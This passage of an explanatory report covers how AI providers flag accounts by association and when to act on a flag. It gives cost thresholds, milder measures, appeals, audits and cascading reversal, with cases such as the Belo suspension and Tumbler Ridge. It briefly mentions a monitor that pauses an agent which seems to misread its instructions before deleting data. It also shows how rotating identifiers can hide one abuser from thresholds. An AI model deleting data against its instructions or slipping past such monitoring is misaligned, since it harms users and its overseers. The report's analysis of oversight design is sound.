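A developer can also use a broad label to decide what to examine and a narrower test to decide what to block. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) does this to protect private information. Its software lists every private record that might have influenced an outgoing message, and a checker then searches the message for copies, paraphrases and coded references to those records. If the checker finds none, the message can go out even if the agent has read private records. The checker can still make mistakes, but a wrong decision about one message doesn't have to put a label on everything the agent does next.

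## What action to take, and against whom

Once a provider has estimated the chance that an account is in violation, it has to decide whether to act. That decision depends on how much the action would harm an innocent user and how much harm a violator would do if left alone.

### Setting a threshold

Let C1 be the cost of acting against an innocent user, C2 the cost of missing a violation, and q the chance that the account is in violation. Acting does harm only if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is C1 × (1 − q). Doing nothing does harm only if the user is a violator, so its expected cost is C2 × q. The provider should act when doing nothing would cost more:

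C2 × q > C1 × (1 − q)

Solving for q gives the threshold:

q > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful restriction. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In the running example, the chance of violation is 45.5% at hop one, 23.3% at hop two and 12.1% at hop three, so the provider should restrict accounts at the first two hops but not the third.

Comparing the total harms gives the same answer. If each wrongful restriction counts as one unit of harm, restricting all 400 accounts at hop two causes 307 units and prevents 372. Doing the same at hop three causes 7,030 units and prevents 3,880.

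Even at hop two, more than three-quarters of the people affected are innocent. A reasonable objection is that a provider shouldn't penalise anyone who is probably innocent, whatever the totals. That rule sets the threshold at a 50% or higher probability of a violation, which means treating a wrongful restriction as at least as bad as a missed violation. No account in the running example would reach it through its link alone.

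A provider has to judge how much harm each kind of error does, and it may get this wrong because most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the provider $100 in lost revenue, and it expects each missed violation to cost $9,900 in legal claims. If it counts only its own money, its threshold for suspending an account is a 1% chance of a violation. That is the base rate in the running example, so the provider would have grounds to suspend every account on the service, linked or not. A result like this usually means that the provider has left out some of the harm, such as users' lost work, or that it needs a less harmful action.

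### Milder actions

A milder action does less harm to innocent users, but it also stops less abuse. A milder action lowers the threshold only if the harm falls by a larger proportion than the benefit. The table uses invented values, in the same units as before.

| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is a violator | Better than doing nothing | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
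| Identity check | 0.1 | 2 | Above 5% | 5% to 31% |
| Temporary suspension | 1 | 4 | Above 20% | 31% to 71% |
| Permanent ban | 6 | 6 | Above 50% | Above 71% |

Having a milder action available also raises the threshold for harsher ones. At hop two, suspending an account prevents 0.93 units of harm on average and causes 0.77, a net gain of 0.16. An identity check has a net gain of 0.39. The provider should therefore check accounts at hop two instead of suspending them, even though they are above the 20% threshold. It should also check accounts at hop three, and suspend only those at hop one.

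These results assume that innocent people pass the check. If 5% of them fail and permanently lose their accounts, the average harm rises from 0.1 to 0.4 units and the threshold rises from 5% to 17%, so accounts at hop three no longer qualify.

Failures of this kind may already be happening. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, say they lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. OpenAI says on its help page about warnings and closures that it may deactivate an account until the owner completes a required identity or age check, so a person without suitable documents could lose access without breaking any other rule.

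An identity check is most useful when it is unclear who owns an account. For example, it can distinguish a bookkeeper from the banned person whose subscription the bookkeeper pays for, but it can't show whether someone who asked for a network scanner meant to attack anyone.

Reduced access, such as a weaker model or slower replies, spares users from handing over documents, but it does more harm if the provider hides it, because people may waste days looking for a fault in their own work. After Anthropic made its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 visible, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

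One of the mildest measures in use is to pause a single conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the company may do this if an agent running on one of its Astra models seems to have misread its instructions, for example before deleting data. The user reads an explanation and can often let the agent continue, in which case a false alarm wastes a few minutes. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't keep, the conversation ends for good, so a false alarm could make the user lose a whole task.

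### The Belo suspension

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American company that offers international transfers and prepaid cards. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, wrote on X that staff had lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Belo also had access to Google's Gemini, but according to Mint, switching would have meant leaving the histories and connections behind. If 60 people each lost one working day, Belo lost about three months of one person's work.

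Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* printed the suspension notice in full. In the notice, Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" but named no rule or conduct. It also said that its team had reviewed the signals to validate the system's findings. Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours and apologised. Molina wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive.

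Anthropic has not disclosed what triggered the suspension, so it may or may not have begun with one employee's account. If Molina is right, a human review failed to catch the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic may have restored access because of the appeal or because of the publicity. If it was the publicity, a company with fewer followers might not have had its access restored.

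*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified forum post by alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology firm, describes a similar suspension of about 70 users. Each person reportedly received an email worded like an individual ban, and alpinisme searched their own recent activity for a cause until colleagues mentioned the same email on Slack. Staff wondered whether conversations about fertiliser were to blame, but they had heard nothing a day and a half later.

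The firm's separate API account, through which its software used Claude, kept working, and the firm received a renewal bill for it. However, the firm's administrators could no longer log in to see usage or billing. If this report is accurate, the suspension would have done most of the harm of a full suspension, because it stopped the staff from working, but given less protection, because the firm could still reach the model through the API.

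### The Tumbler Ridge second account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that was discussing gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. The user then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026, they killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide.

Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said that OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but that it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. She promised to strengthen the system and prioritize the highest-risk offenders. OpenAI has not explained which links the system checked or why it missed the second account.

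The second account also contained strong evidence. The user opened it soon after the ban and used it for about eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which drew on three sources and material from the chat history. The user told ChatGPT about the ban, discussed firearms and explosives, and asked about the timing of earlier school shootings. A provider could have flagged this account for its conduct alone, without linking it to the banned account. Knowing about the earlier ban would have made that conduct more alarming and given a reviewer a reason to look sooner.

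Closing the second account might not have prevented the attack, since the user could have opened a third. Discovering it would have mattered more if OpenAI had told the police. In 2025 the company considered reporting the first account to them but decided that it showed no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI told CityNews that it set a higher threshold for a police referral than for a ban because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). In the formula, a wrongful referral has a higher C1 than a wrongful ban.

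OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that if OpenAI found the first account today, it would refer it to the police.

The courts are now examining the decision. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reported 30 new complaints in September, which allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. One of the April complaints alleges that the company also failed to act when the user created the second account (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI says it did not know about that account until after the shooting.

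Belo's staff complained within hours, while the missed account went undetected for about eight months because its owner had no reason to report it. A provider that adjusts its thresholds in response to complaints will therefore tend to set them too high, until a disaster leads it to lower them.

A single disaster is also a poor measure of C2, because very few people who return after a ban go on to kill anyone. The provider needs the average harm for each type of violation. A missed account that discusses killing people has a small chance of causing enormous harm, while a missed spam account will almost certainly cause a little harm. A single threshold for both would make the provider too slow to act on threats or too quick to act on spam.

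### One user or the whole organisation

Suspending an organisation multiplies the harm from a mistake. Suppose a firm has 60 accounts and the provider is certain that one of them is in violation. Using the harm values from the first example, suspending the whole firm does 59 units of harm to prevent four. Suspension is worthwhile only if more than 12 of the 60 accounts, or 20%, are in violation.

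One flagged account is very weak evidence about a firm of this size, just as one violator is weak evidence about a hub. If the provider's test flags 1.9% of accounts, as in the opening example, suspending every firm with a flagged employee would suspend about two-thirds of the provider's ordinary customers of that size.

Action against the organisation makes sense when the organisation itself is responsible, for example because it ordered the abuse or its owner breaks the ownership rule. It can also make sense when the provider can't tell the users apart, which is a common problem with the API.

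OpenAI's solution is the *safety identifier*, a code that a business attaches to each request to show which end user it came from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. Each user's code stays the same, so OpenAI can see that 50 suspicious requests came from one person without learning who that is.

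If one of a homework app's 5,000 users plans a cyberattack, user identifiers let OpenAI cut off that user instead of the whole organisation. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how a business can pass the same kind of identifier to Anthropic and Meta.

The identifiers are optional, and a customer usually can't tell whether an app uses them. They also depend on the business being honest and competent. A reseller that gave every request a new identifier would make one heavy abuser look like thousands of occasional users, none of them above the threshold, so the provider still needs to track the organisation's total. Carelessness can have a similar effect, because identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions unless the business sends the same code each time.

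A narrower action can also be harder to reverse. For risky biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI may completely block the identifier a business uses for a customer when it has high confidence in a violation. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The business could give a wrongly blocked customer a new one, but that would look the same as helping a violator return, and OpenAI tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

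### Warnings, time limits and appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have several steps short of a permanent ban. The table gives their main rules as of late 2026.

| Situation | What the provider may do | How the customer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected violation by an OpenAI account holder | Warning, temporary suspension or permanent closure | Appeal link in the notice |
| Suspicious cybersecurity requests through OpenAI's API | Temporary loss of access to the model, with a seven-day period | Contact support to ask for earlier restoration |
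| Risky biology or chemistry requests through OpenAI's API | Delayed replies, then an error and a warning email, then loss of access if the requests continue, usually after seven days | Correct the problem after the warning, or apply for special access for legitimate research |
| Suspected violation by a Claude user | Warning or ban | Email about a warning, or an appeal form after logging in |
| Unusual activity in an organisation that uses Claude | Pause for the whole organisation | "Request a review" button |

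OpenAI promises human review and warnings before its cybersecurity checks cut off an individual API user. It mentions neither when it describes cutting off a whole organisation, although that affects more people. OpenAI treats suspected account theft as a security restriction, separate from a safety suspension, which should help keep a victim's record clean.

Anthropic now tells members of a paused organisation that their own accounts are in good standing, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. This notice would have spared the agricultural firm's staff from searching for something they had personally done wrong. Banned users can log in to export their data, though Anthropic may limit what they can export, depending on the violation. In an email about its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic (2026) offers people who do security work a separate form for reporting false positives.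 The programme approves organisations by their ID, so an approved researcher's requests may still be blocked if they come from the wrong organisation account.

A provider with slow appeals needs much stronger evidence before it suspends anyone. Suppose a wrongful suspension does one unit of harm per day and a missed violation does four units in total. If appeals take one day, the provider can suspend accounts with a chance of violation above 20%. If they take ten days, the threshold rises to 10/14, or 71%. According to Anthropic's page, its replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch.

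### Corroboration and expiry

Several other rules can limit how far a mistake spreads. The most important is that an association flag should never become a seed for further flags without *independent corroboration*, meaning evidence about the linked account that does not come from the original seed flag or the link. Otherwise, a program that runs nightly could flag new accounts because of their links to accounts it had flagged only by association the night before.

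Corroboration can be very effective even when the test is imperfect. Suppose the provider checks the 400 accounts at hop two with an independent test of their conduct that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts. The test flags about 84 of the 93 violators and three of the 307 innocent accounts. The provider can then act on 87 accounts, about 97% of them in violation, instead of on 400 that are mostly innocent.

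The rule misses nine violators and requires testing everyone. It could also protect members of a coordinated group whose requests look harmless one at a time. A provider can avoid this by accepting evidence about the group's conduct, such as hundreds of accounts that each request a different part of the same dataset. That evidence is still independent if it doesn't rely on the shared card or address that first connected the accounts. The rule would not have protected the second account in Tumbler Ridge, because its own conversations provided ample corroboration.

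Flags should also expire, because people change jobs, replace cards and recover stolen accounts. Suppose a new link has a strength of 0.5, and the strength halves every six months. After a year it is 0.125, the same as the combined strength of three new links in a row, and an account one hop from the seed has a 12.1% chance of being in violation. With a threshold of 20%, the provider should drop the association flag after about seven months unless it finds new evidence. Copying the flag into another database, or rerunning the search on the same records, should not delay its expiry.

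If flags expire, violators can wait and then return. A rule that deleted every flag after 90 days would have erased the record of the Tumbler Ridge ban about five months before the attack. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping confirmed flags for serious violence much longer than unconfirmed association flags. It can also set the waiting period according to how quickly each type of link loses value as evidence. A network address loses value much faster than a verified identity document.

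### Batches and reviewers

Limiting how many accounts a rule can restrict at once gives the provider time to notice a mistake. If a faulty update leaves only 20% of 400 flags correct, restricting all 400 accounts harms 320 innocent users. If the provider instead restricts 50 accounts first and investigates 20 of those at random, it finds that about 16 of the 20 belong to innocent users and can stop after harming about 40.

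Providers sometimes suspend many accounts by mistake. OpenAI reported on its status page that an issue had incorrectly suspended some users' accounts. It restored them but still had to repair their subscriptions and credits. In the forum thread *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a reply to the user vrbarros announced an automated, system-wide reversal of suspensions from Antigravity, Google's coding tool. vrbarros suspected that a browser extension for tracking usage limits had triggered the flag.

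The limit has to apply to each rule or group of linked accounts, because there are far too many bans for a person to approve them all. According to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Banning accounts in small batches also alerts the operator of a real network, who may move the remaining accounts before the provider reaches them. In urgent cases, the provider could let a second investigator approve a larger batch after checking a random sample.

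Human review helps only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the software. The provider should therefore keep an account's links from biasing the reviewer. It can first show only the account's own conduct and ask the reviewer to record a judgement, then reveal the links and let the reviewer revise it. Any change would show how much the links influenced the decision.

In its notice to Belo, Anthropic described the review as a way to validate the system's findings. It didn't say what the reviewers saw or in what order, but people who are given a conclusion to validate are more likely to agree with it.

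Reviewing a user's conduct before their links to other users takes longer and exposes more of their private conversations. Reviewers can also miss a coordinated campaign at the first stage, so they need to see the links eventually. The extra time is easiest to justify for harsh actions and large groups, such as suspending 60 colleagues, and is hardly needed for a pause that the user can lift in a minute.

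## How to audit association flags and reverse wrong ones

Even a careful provider will flag some innocent accounts by association, so it needs to know how many and undo the damage. Outsiders have little evidence of these errors except the number of bans that providers reverse on appeal.

### Bans, appeals and overturns

Anthropic published its first half-yearly totals in *Platform Security* (2025) and later ones in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), with new editions in January and July 2026.

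| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is an error rate, because the overturns don't include innocent users who never appealed. In the latest period there were only 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If one in ten innocent users appealed and all of them won, 420,000 bans (3.7%) were mistakes. If instead only one in 50 appealed, 2.1 million (18%) were.

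The number of bans is misleading too, because spammers can open accounts in bulk with a program and have little reason to appeal when they lose one. If 11 million of the 11.4 million bans were on such accounts, and all the overturned bans were on innocent people's accounts, then at least 42,000 of the other 400,000 bans, or more than one in ten, were wrong.

From late 2025 to early 2026, bans rose about eightfold and overturns about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. One faulty rule that caught thousands of people could also explain part of the rise.

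Anthropic doesn't report bans by association separately, so even an accurate overall error rate would be little help in judging them. If 5% of the bans in early 2026 were by association and a quarter of those were wrong, 142,500 accounts would have lost access by mistake, but this would add only 1.25 percentage points to the overall error rate.

### What other companies publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI also reports on its European users under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes online services disclose how they moderate content. The report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", which describes how experts check the work of human reviewers but gives no error rate for account closures.

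OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals would be difficult to compare. Anthropic's table counts bans, while OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions and may record several actions over a single piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

The largest online platforms disclose more. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' EU reports, they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they gave an outcome in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% for YouTube and 93.5% for the clothing retailer SHEIN. Many of these complaints probably concerned posts or products, not accounts. A high rate may mean that a company makes many mistakes or that it corrects them willingly, and a low rate may mean that its decisions are accurate or that its reviewers are reluctant to change them.

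Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies decided 7,770 cases in the same half-year and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. People probably pursue their strongest cases that far, so the figure doesn't apply to complaints in general, but it is a reason not to rely only on a company's reviews of its own decisions.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the rules include annual independent audits and that regulators can demand data. But an audit of legal compliance may not measure how often flags based on a shared card are wrong.

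### Designing an audit

A provider can audit association flags the same way as seed flags, by investigating a random sample. The sample has to come from all association flags, including those that nobody appealed and those that have expired.

Suppose an auditor picks 400 flags at random and reviewers find that 60 of the accounts were innocent. The estimated error rate, e, is 15%. For a sample of n accounts, the usual 95% margin is:

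margin = 1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

Here the margin is 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many reviews.

The auditor should then break the result down by type of link and number of hops. The 60 mistakes might fall like this:

| Flags | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared card, one hop | 240 | 12 | 5% | 2.8 |
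| Shared address, one hop | 100 | 18 | 18% | 7.5 |
| Any link, two hops | 60 | 30 | 50% | 12.7 |
| All | 400 | 60 | 15% | 3.5 |

The provider could reasonably keep using card links and stop flagging at two hops, which it couldn't have learned from the 15% average. To measure the rate for two-hop flags to within 3.5 points, it would need to review about 784 of them. If the auditor reviews extra accounts from a small group, the overall rate has to weight each group by its share of all flags. A simple average of the three rates above would give 24% instead of 15%.

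These margins assume each account is a separate test, but flags that come from the same seed tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × r), where m is the number of sampled accounts per seed and r measures how closely results from the same seed agree, usually from 0 to 1. With ten accounts per seed and an r of 0.5, the margin grows from 3.5 points to 8.2. Spreading the sample over as many seeds as possible avoids most of this increase.

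Reviewers shouldn't know how an account is connected to others, just as when the provider measures a link. Case notes and warning banners can reveal these connections. An account's suspension can too, if none of the unflagged accounts mixed in for comparison are suspended.

The reviewers' own mistakes can distort the result badly. Suppose they clear 10% of real violators, and wrongly find a violation in 3% of innocent accounts. If they clear 15% of the sample, the true error rate is only about 6%:

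(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.97 − 0.10) = 0.057

The provider can estimate these two rates by giving reviewers some accounts whose status it already knows. Reviewers also need a "can't tell" option, especially for members of a coordinated campaign whose individual requests look harmless. If they clear 60 of the 400 accounts and can't decide on another 40, the auditor should report an error rate of 15% to 25%.

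An audit can also check the probabilities in the provider's records. In the running example, an account at hop one has a 45.5% chance of being in violation, so a sample of 200 such accounts should contain about 91 violators. The 109 innocent accounts would be consistent with that estimate, and would be a serious problem only if the provider had suspended them all as though their guilt were certain. If reviewers found only 60 violators, the link would be weaker than the provider thought. With the seeds still at 90% precision, the decay formula would then give a link strength of about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

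### Why later violations don't prove a flag right

Auditing flags by waiting to see whether flagged accounts later break the rules can make wrong flags look right. A provider watches flagged accounts more closely, so it finds more violations there even if they behave like everyone else.

Suppose 4% of all accounts break a minor rule in a year. A provider reads everything that 1,000 flagged accounts send and finds 40 violators. It reads only one in 50 of its other accounts, so it finds fewer than one violator for every 1,000 of those accounts. The flagged accounts appear to break the rule 50 times as often, although the true rate is the same.

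In March 2013, Chicago's police circulated the names of 426 people they considered at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version of this Strategic Subjects List scored people largely by their associates. It counted how many of the people arrested alongside someone had later become homicide victims, and did the same for people arrested alongside those associates. The score predicted who would be killed, not who would shoot someone, but police treated everyone on the list as a person of interest.

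Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, a study by researchers at the RAND Corporation, compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the next year, those on the list were:

- 39% more likely to have some recorded interaction with the police;
- no more or less likely to be shot or killed;
- 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

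The researchers had already matched the two groups on criminal history and adjusted for differences in risk scores, which makes it less likely that the last result came from the list picking out dangerous people. They also found that the additional police contact didn't explain the arrests. Their explanation came from the police, who said that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, two people who had done the same thing had different chances of arrest because only one was on the list.

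Saunders and colleagues think the list may have helped police catch more of the people responsible for shootings. They found no convincing evidence that it caused more shootings, but they couldn't rule this out. Only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, so the figures are consistent with anything from about 1.2 to 6.7 times the usual risk of such an arrest. Arrest for a shooting was the only one of five measures of gun violence that clearly differed.

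An arrest is also weaker evidence than a conviction. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis at Duke University, found that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. This could be because police sometimes arrested people on the list with too little evidence.

The list did identify people at unusual risk. Three of the 426 people on it were killed within a year, a rate more than 200 times that of residents without a criminal record. But the other 423 were not killed, and the list missed 402 of the city's 405 homicide victims.

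By 2016 the police were citing later events as evidence that the list was accurate. They told Chicago magazine that it included 80% of the people arrested in connection with shootings and three out of four shooting victims. If detectives were still using the list to look for suspects, it had helped to produce the arrest figure. The victim figure is better evidence, because being shot doesn't depend on where detectives look, but it doesn't show what share of the people on the list were shot.

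Mistakes could also accumulate in people's records. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that the scores, which Chicago has since stopped using, appeared in arrest records and helped police choose people for targeted busts. Community Resource Hub's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* summarises the city inspector general's concern that police action influenced by the scores may have penalised people for arrests that never led to a conviction. An AI provider risks a similar accumulation of mistakes if it uses its own flags as training labels.

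For a fair test, reviewers have to examine flagged and unflagged accounts equally closely. For mild measures, a provider could randomly choose one in ten eligible accounts to leave unflagged, then have reviewers compare the two groups after six months without knowing which accounts were flagged. It shouldn't run this experiment on accounts whose users may be planning violence. Chicago's police were unwilling to choose at random, so the researchers had to build a comparison group afterwards. A provider should also count only violations of the kind it originally suspected, so discovering that the owner of an account flagged for hacking shares a login with a colleague doesn't prove the flag right.

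### Recalculating after a mistake

When a provider discovers that a seed flag was wrong, restoring that account is only the first step. Restoring Belo's accounts, for instance, would not by itself have removed any flags that other accounts received because of them.

To find the flags that came from a withdrawn seed, the provider needs a dated record of the seed and every link that led from it to each flag. The record should also list what the provider did because of each flag and who received a copy of it. A program can then trace everything that depended on the seed.

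If an investigation completely clears the seed account, the chance that the account broke the rules falls to zero. The decay formula then gives a contact k hops away a chance of p × (1 − λ^k). With the running example's base rate (p) of 1% and link strength (λ) of 0.5, the figures change as follows.

| Hop | Accounts | Chance before | Chance after the seed is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45.5% | 0.5% |
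| 2 | 400 | 23.3% | 0.75% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 12.1% | 0.88% |

All three figures are now below the base rate, because a link to an innocent account is slight evidence of innocence. Auditors should remove any flag that was based only on this seed, along with any restriction that resulted from the flag.

Some accounts will have other evidence against them, so the provider should recalculate their scores instead of deleting every flag. For example, an account with independent links to two flagged accounts has a 98.6% chance of being in violation. If an investigation clears one of those two, the linked account's chance falls to 29%. Under the invented costs in the previous section, the provider should then lift its suspension and ask for an identity check.

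If a reviewer finds that an account's own conduct broke the rules, the account keeps its flag and can serve as a seed for accounts further along the chain of associations. The finding can't rest on something the flag caused, such as a new account that someone opened after a wrongful suspension.

A flag can be overturned without proof of innocence. A reviewer may decide only that the evidence was too thin, and lower the seed account's estimated chance of violation from 90% to 30%. The estimate for its direct contacts then falls to 15.5%, rather than the 0.5% that would apply if the review had ruled out a violation. If a thief used the account, the violation was real even though the owner is innocent, so the provider should clear the owner's card and home address but keep its record of the thief's device.

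Cascading reversal would give a criminal group a strong reason to focus on getting its seed account cleared, because clearing it could release the others. Recalculation limits this, because members with other evidence against them stay flagged. The provider could also have a second reviewer check any decision that would release many accounts at once.

### Reversal without an appeal

People flagged by association should not have to appeal to have their flags audited and wrong ones reversed. If they appealed as rarely as people banned from Claude do, we would expect fewer than one of the 20 contacts at hop one to appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that the company reverses an action after a successful appeal, but doesn't mention other accounts the company restricted because of the same evidence.

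A provider can sometimes reverse a whole batch of mistaken suspensions quickly. When OpenAI wrongly suspended users on 5 June 2026, it announced that they had their accounts back less than three hours after its first status notice, according to a copy of the notices in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

A user who has already lost an appeal may not get another review, though, even after the company fixes the problem. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user Madbaron complained of losing an appeal just before the fix. Support replied that it could not override or review a final decision, and acknowledged that this was frustrating for people who had appealed before the fix. A later reply said that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed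 it by hand, so the ban may have been correct.

The rule is still a bad one for association flags. An appeal decision depends on the evidence available at the time, and the person who appealed may have been unable to know that the seed was wrong. If a provider withdraws a seed or a faulty version of a classifier, it should reopen every appeal it rejected on that basis. Otherwise, people who appealed early could wait longer than everyone else to get their accounts back.

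### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

A US court case shows how hard it is to remove a mistake after other organisations have copied it. In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form to put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on several government watchlists. Agents were supposed to tick the lists that a person should *not* be on, but Kelley ticked the four he wanted. Ibrahim therefore ended up on the two he had left blank, including the no-fly list, which bars people from boarding aircraft.

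On 2 January 2005 she arrived at San Francisco airport, needing a wheelchair after recent surgery. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. Officials then took her off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day. But they left her name in the central terrorist database, which supplies names to the other lists.

The day after Ibrahim's arrest, a State Department official wrote about a stack of visas awaiting cancellation because of FBI entries, including her student visa. The entries contained "virtually no derogatory information", and the department didn't have time to contact each agent to find out more, so it decided that the existence of an investigation was enough to cancel a visa. It cancelled hers on 31 January. Another official explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

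The error on the form may not have caused the cancellation of Ibrahim's visa. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* says it did, by spreading through other agencies' databases. But the officials' emails refer to the FBI's interest in her, not to the no-fly list, and one of the lists Kelley had meant to choose was the one visa officers consult, so she might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form correctly. Judge Alsup (2014), in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, found only that she had reasonable grounds to suspect a connection.

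Later corrections were incomplete and were sometimes reversed. In December 2005 officials removed her from a list for extra airport screening, but around the same time they added her to lists used by Canada and Australia. In February 2006 an agent asked for her to be removed from every list because the case was closed and she had no connection to terrorism. Officials removed her from the central database that September, restored her in March 2007, removed her again in May and restored her in October 2009 under a secret exception to the usual standard.

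Ibrahim asked for a correction in March 2005. A year later, the Transportation Security Administration replied that it had modified her records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". It didn't say whether it had found a mistake. Kelley didn't learn of his error until lawyers questioned him in September 2013, almost nine years after he made it. A confirmation message reading "this person will be unable to fly" would probably have alerted him at once.

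In January 2014 Judge Alsup ordered the agencies to search all their databases and either delete the wrong entries or add a correction beside them. They also had to declare under oath that they had done so. He explained that correcting the central database would not automatically remove the information it had already sent to the other databases.

The order did not get Ibrahim a visa. The government conceded that she was not a threat, but the judge had read the secret evidence behind the refusals in 2009 and 2013. That evidence was separate from Kelley's form and, if accurate, justified them. The law allows officials to refuse someone who is not personally dangerous, for instance because of a spouse's or parent's activities. The judge ordered the government to tell her which part of the law it had used. This outcome is consistent with recalculating after a mistake, which removes evidence that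 came from the form but keeps independent evidence.

An AI provider that shares flags with other companies needs to confirm that they correct the wrong ones. If ten partners hold a copy of a flag and each has a 95% chance of correcting it, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%, assuming they act independently. The provider can keep a list of recipients and ask each one to confirm the correction. It could also let partners look up the current record instead of sending them copies. It can test whether reversal works by flagging a dummy account, letting the flag spread, withdrawing it, and searching every system for flags that remain.
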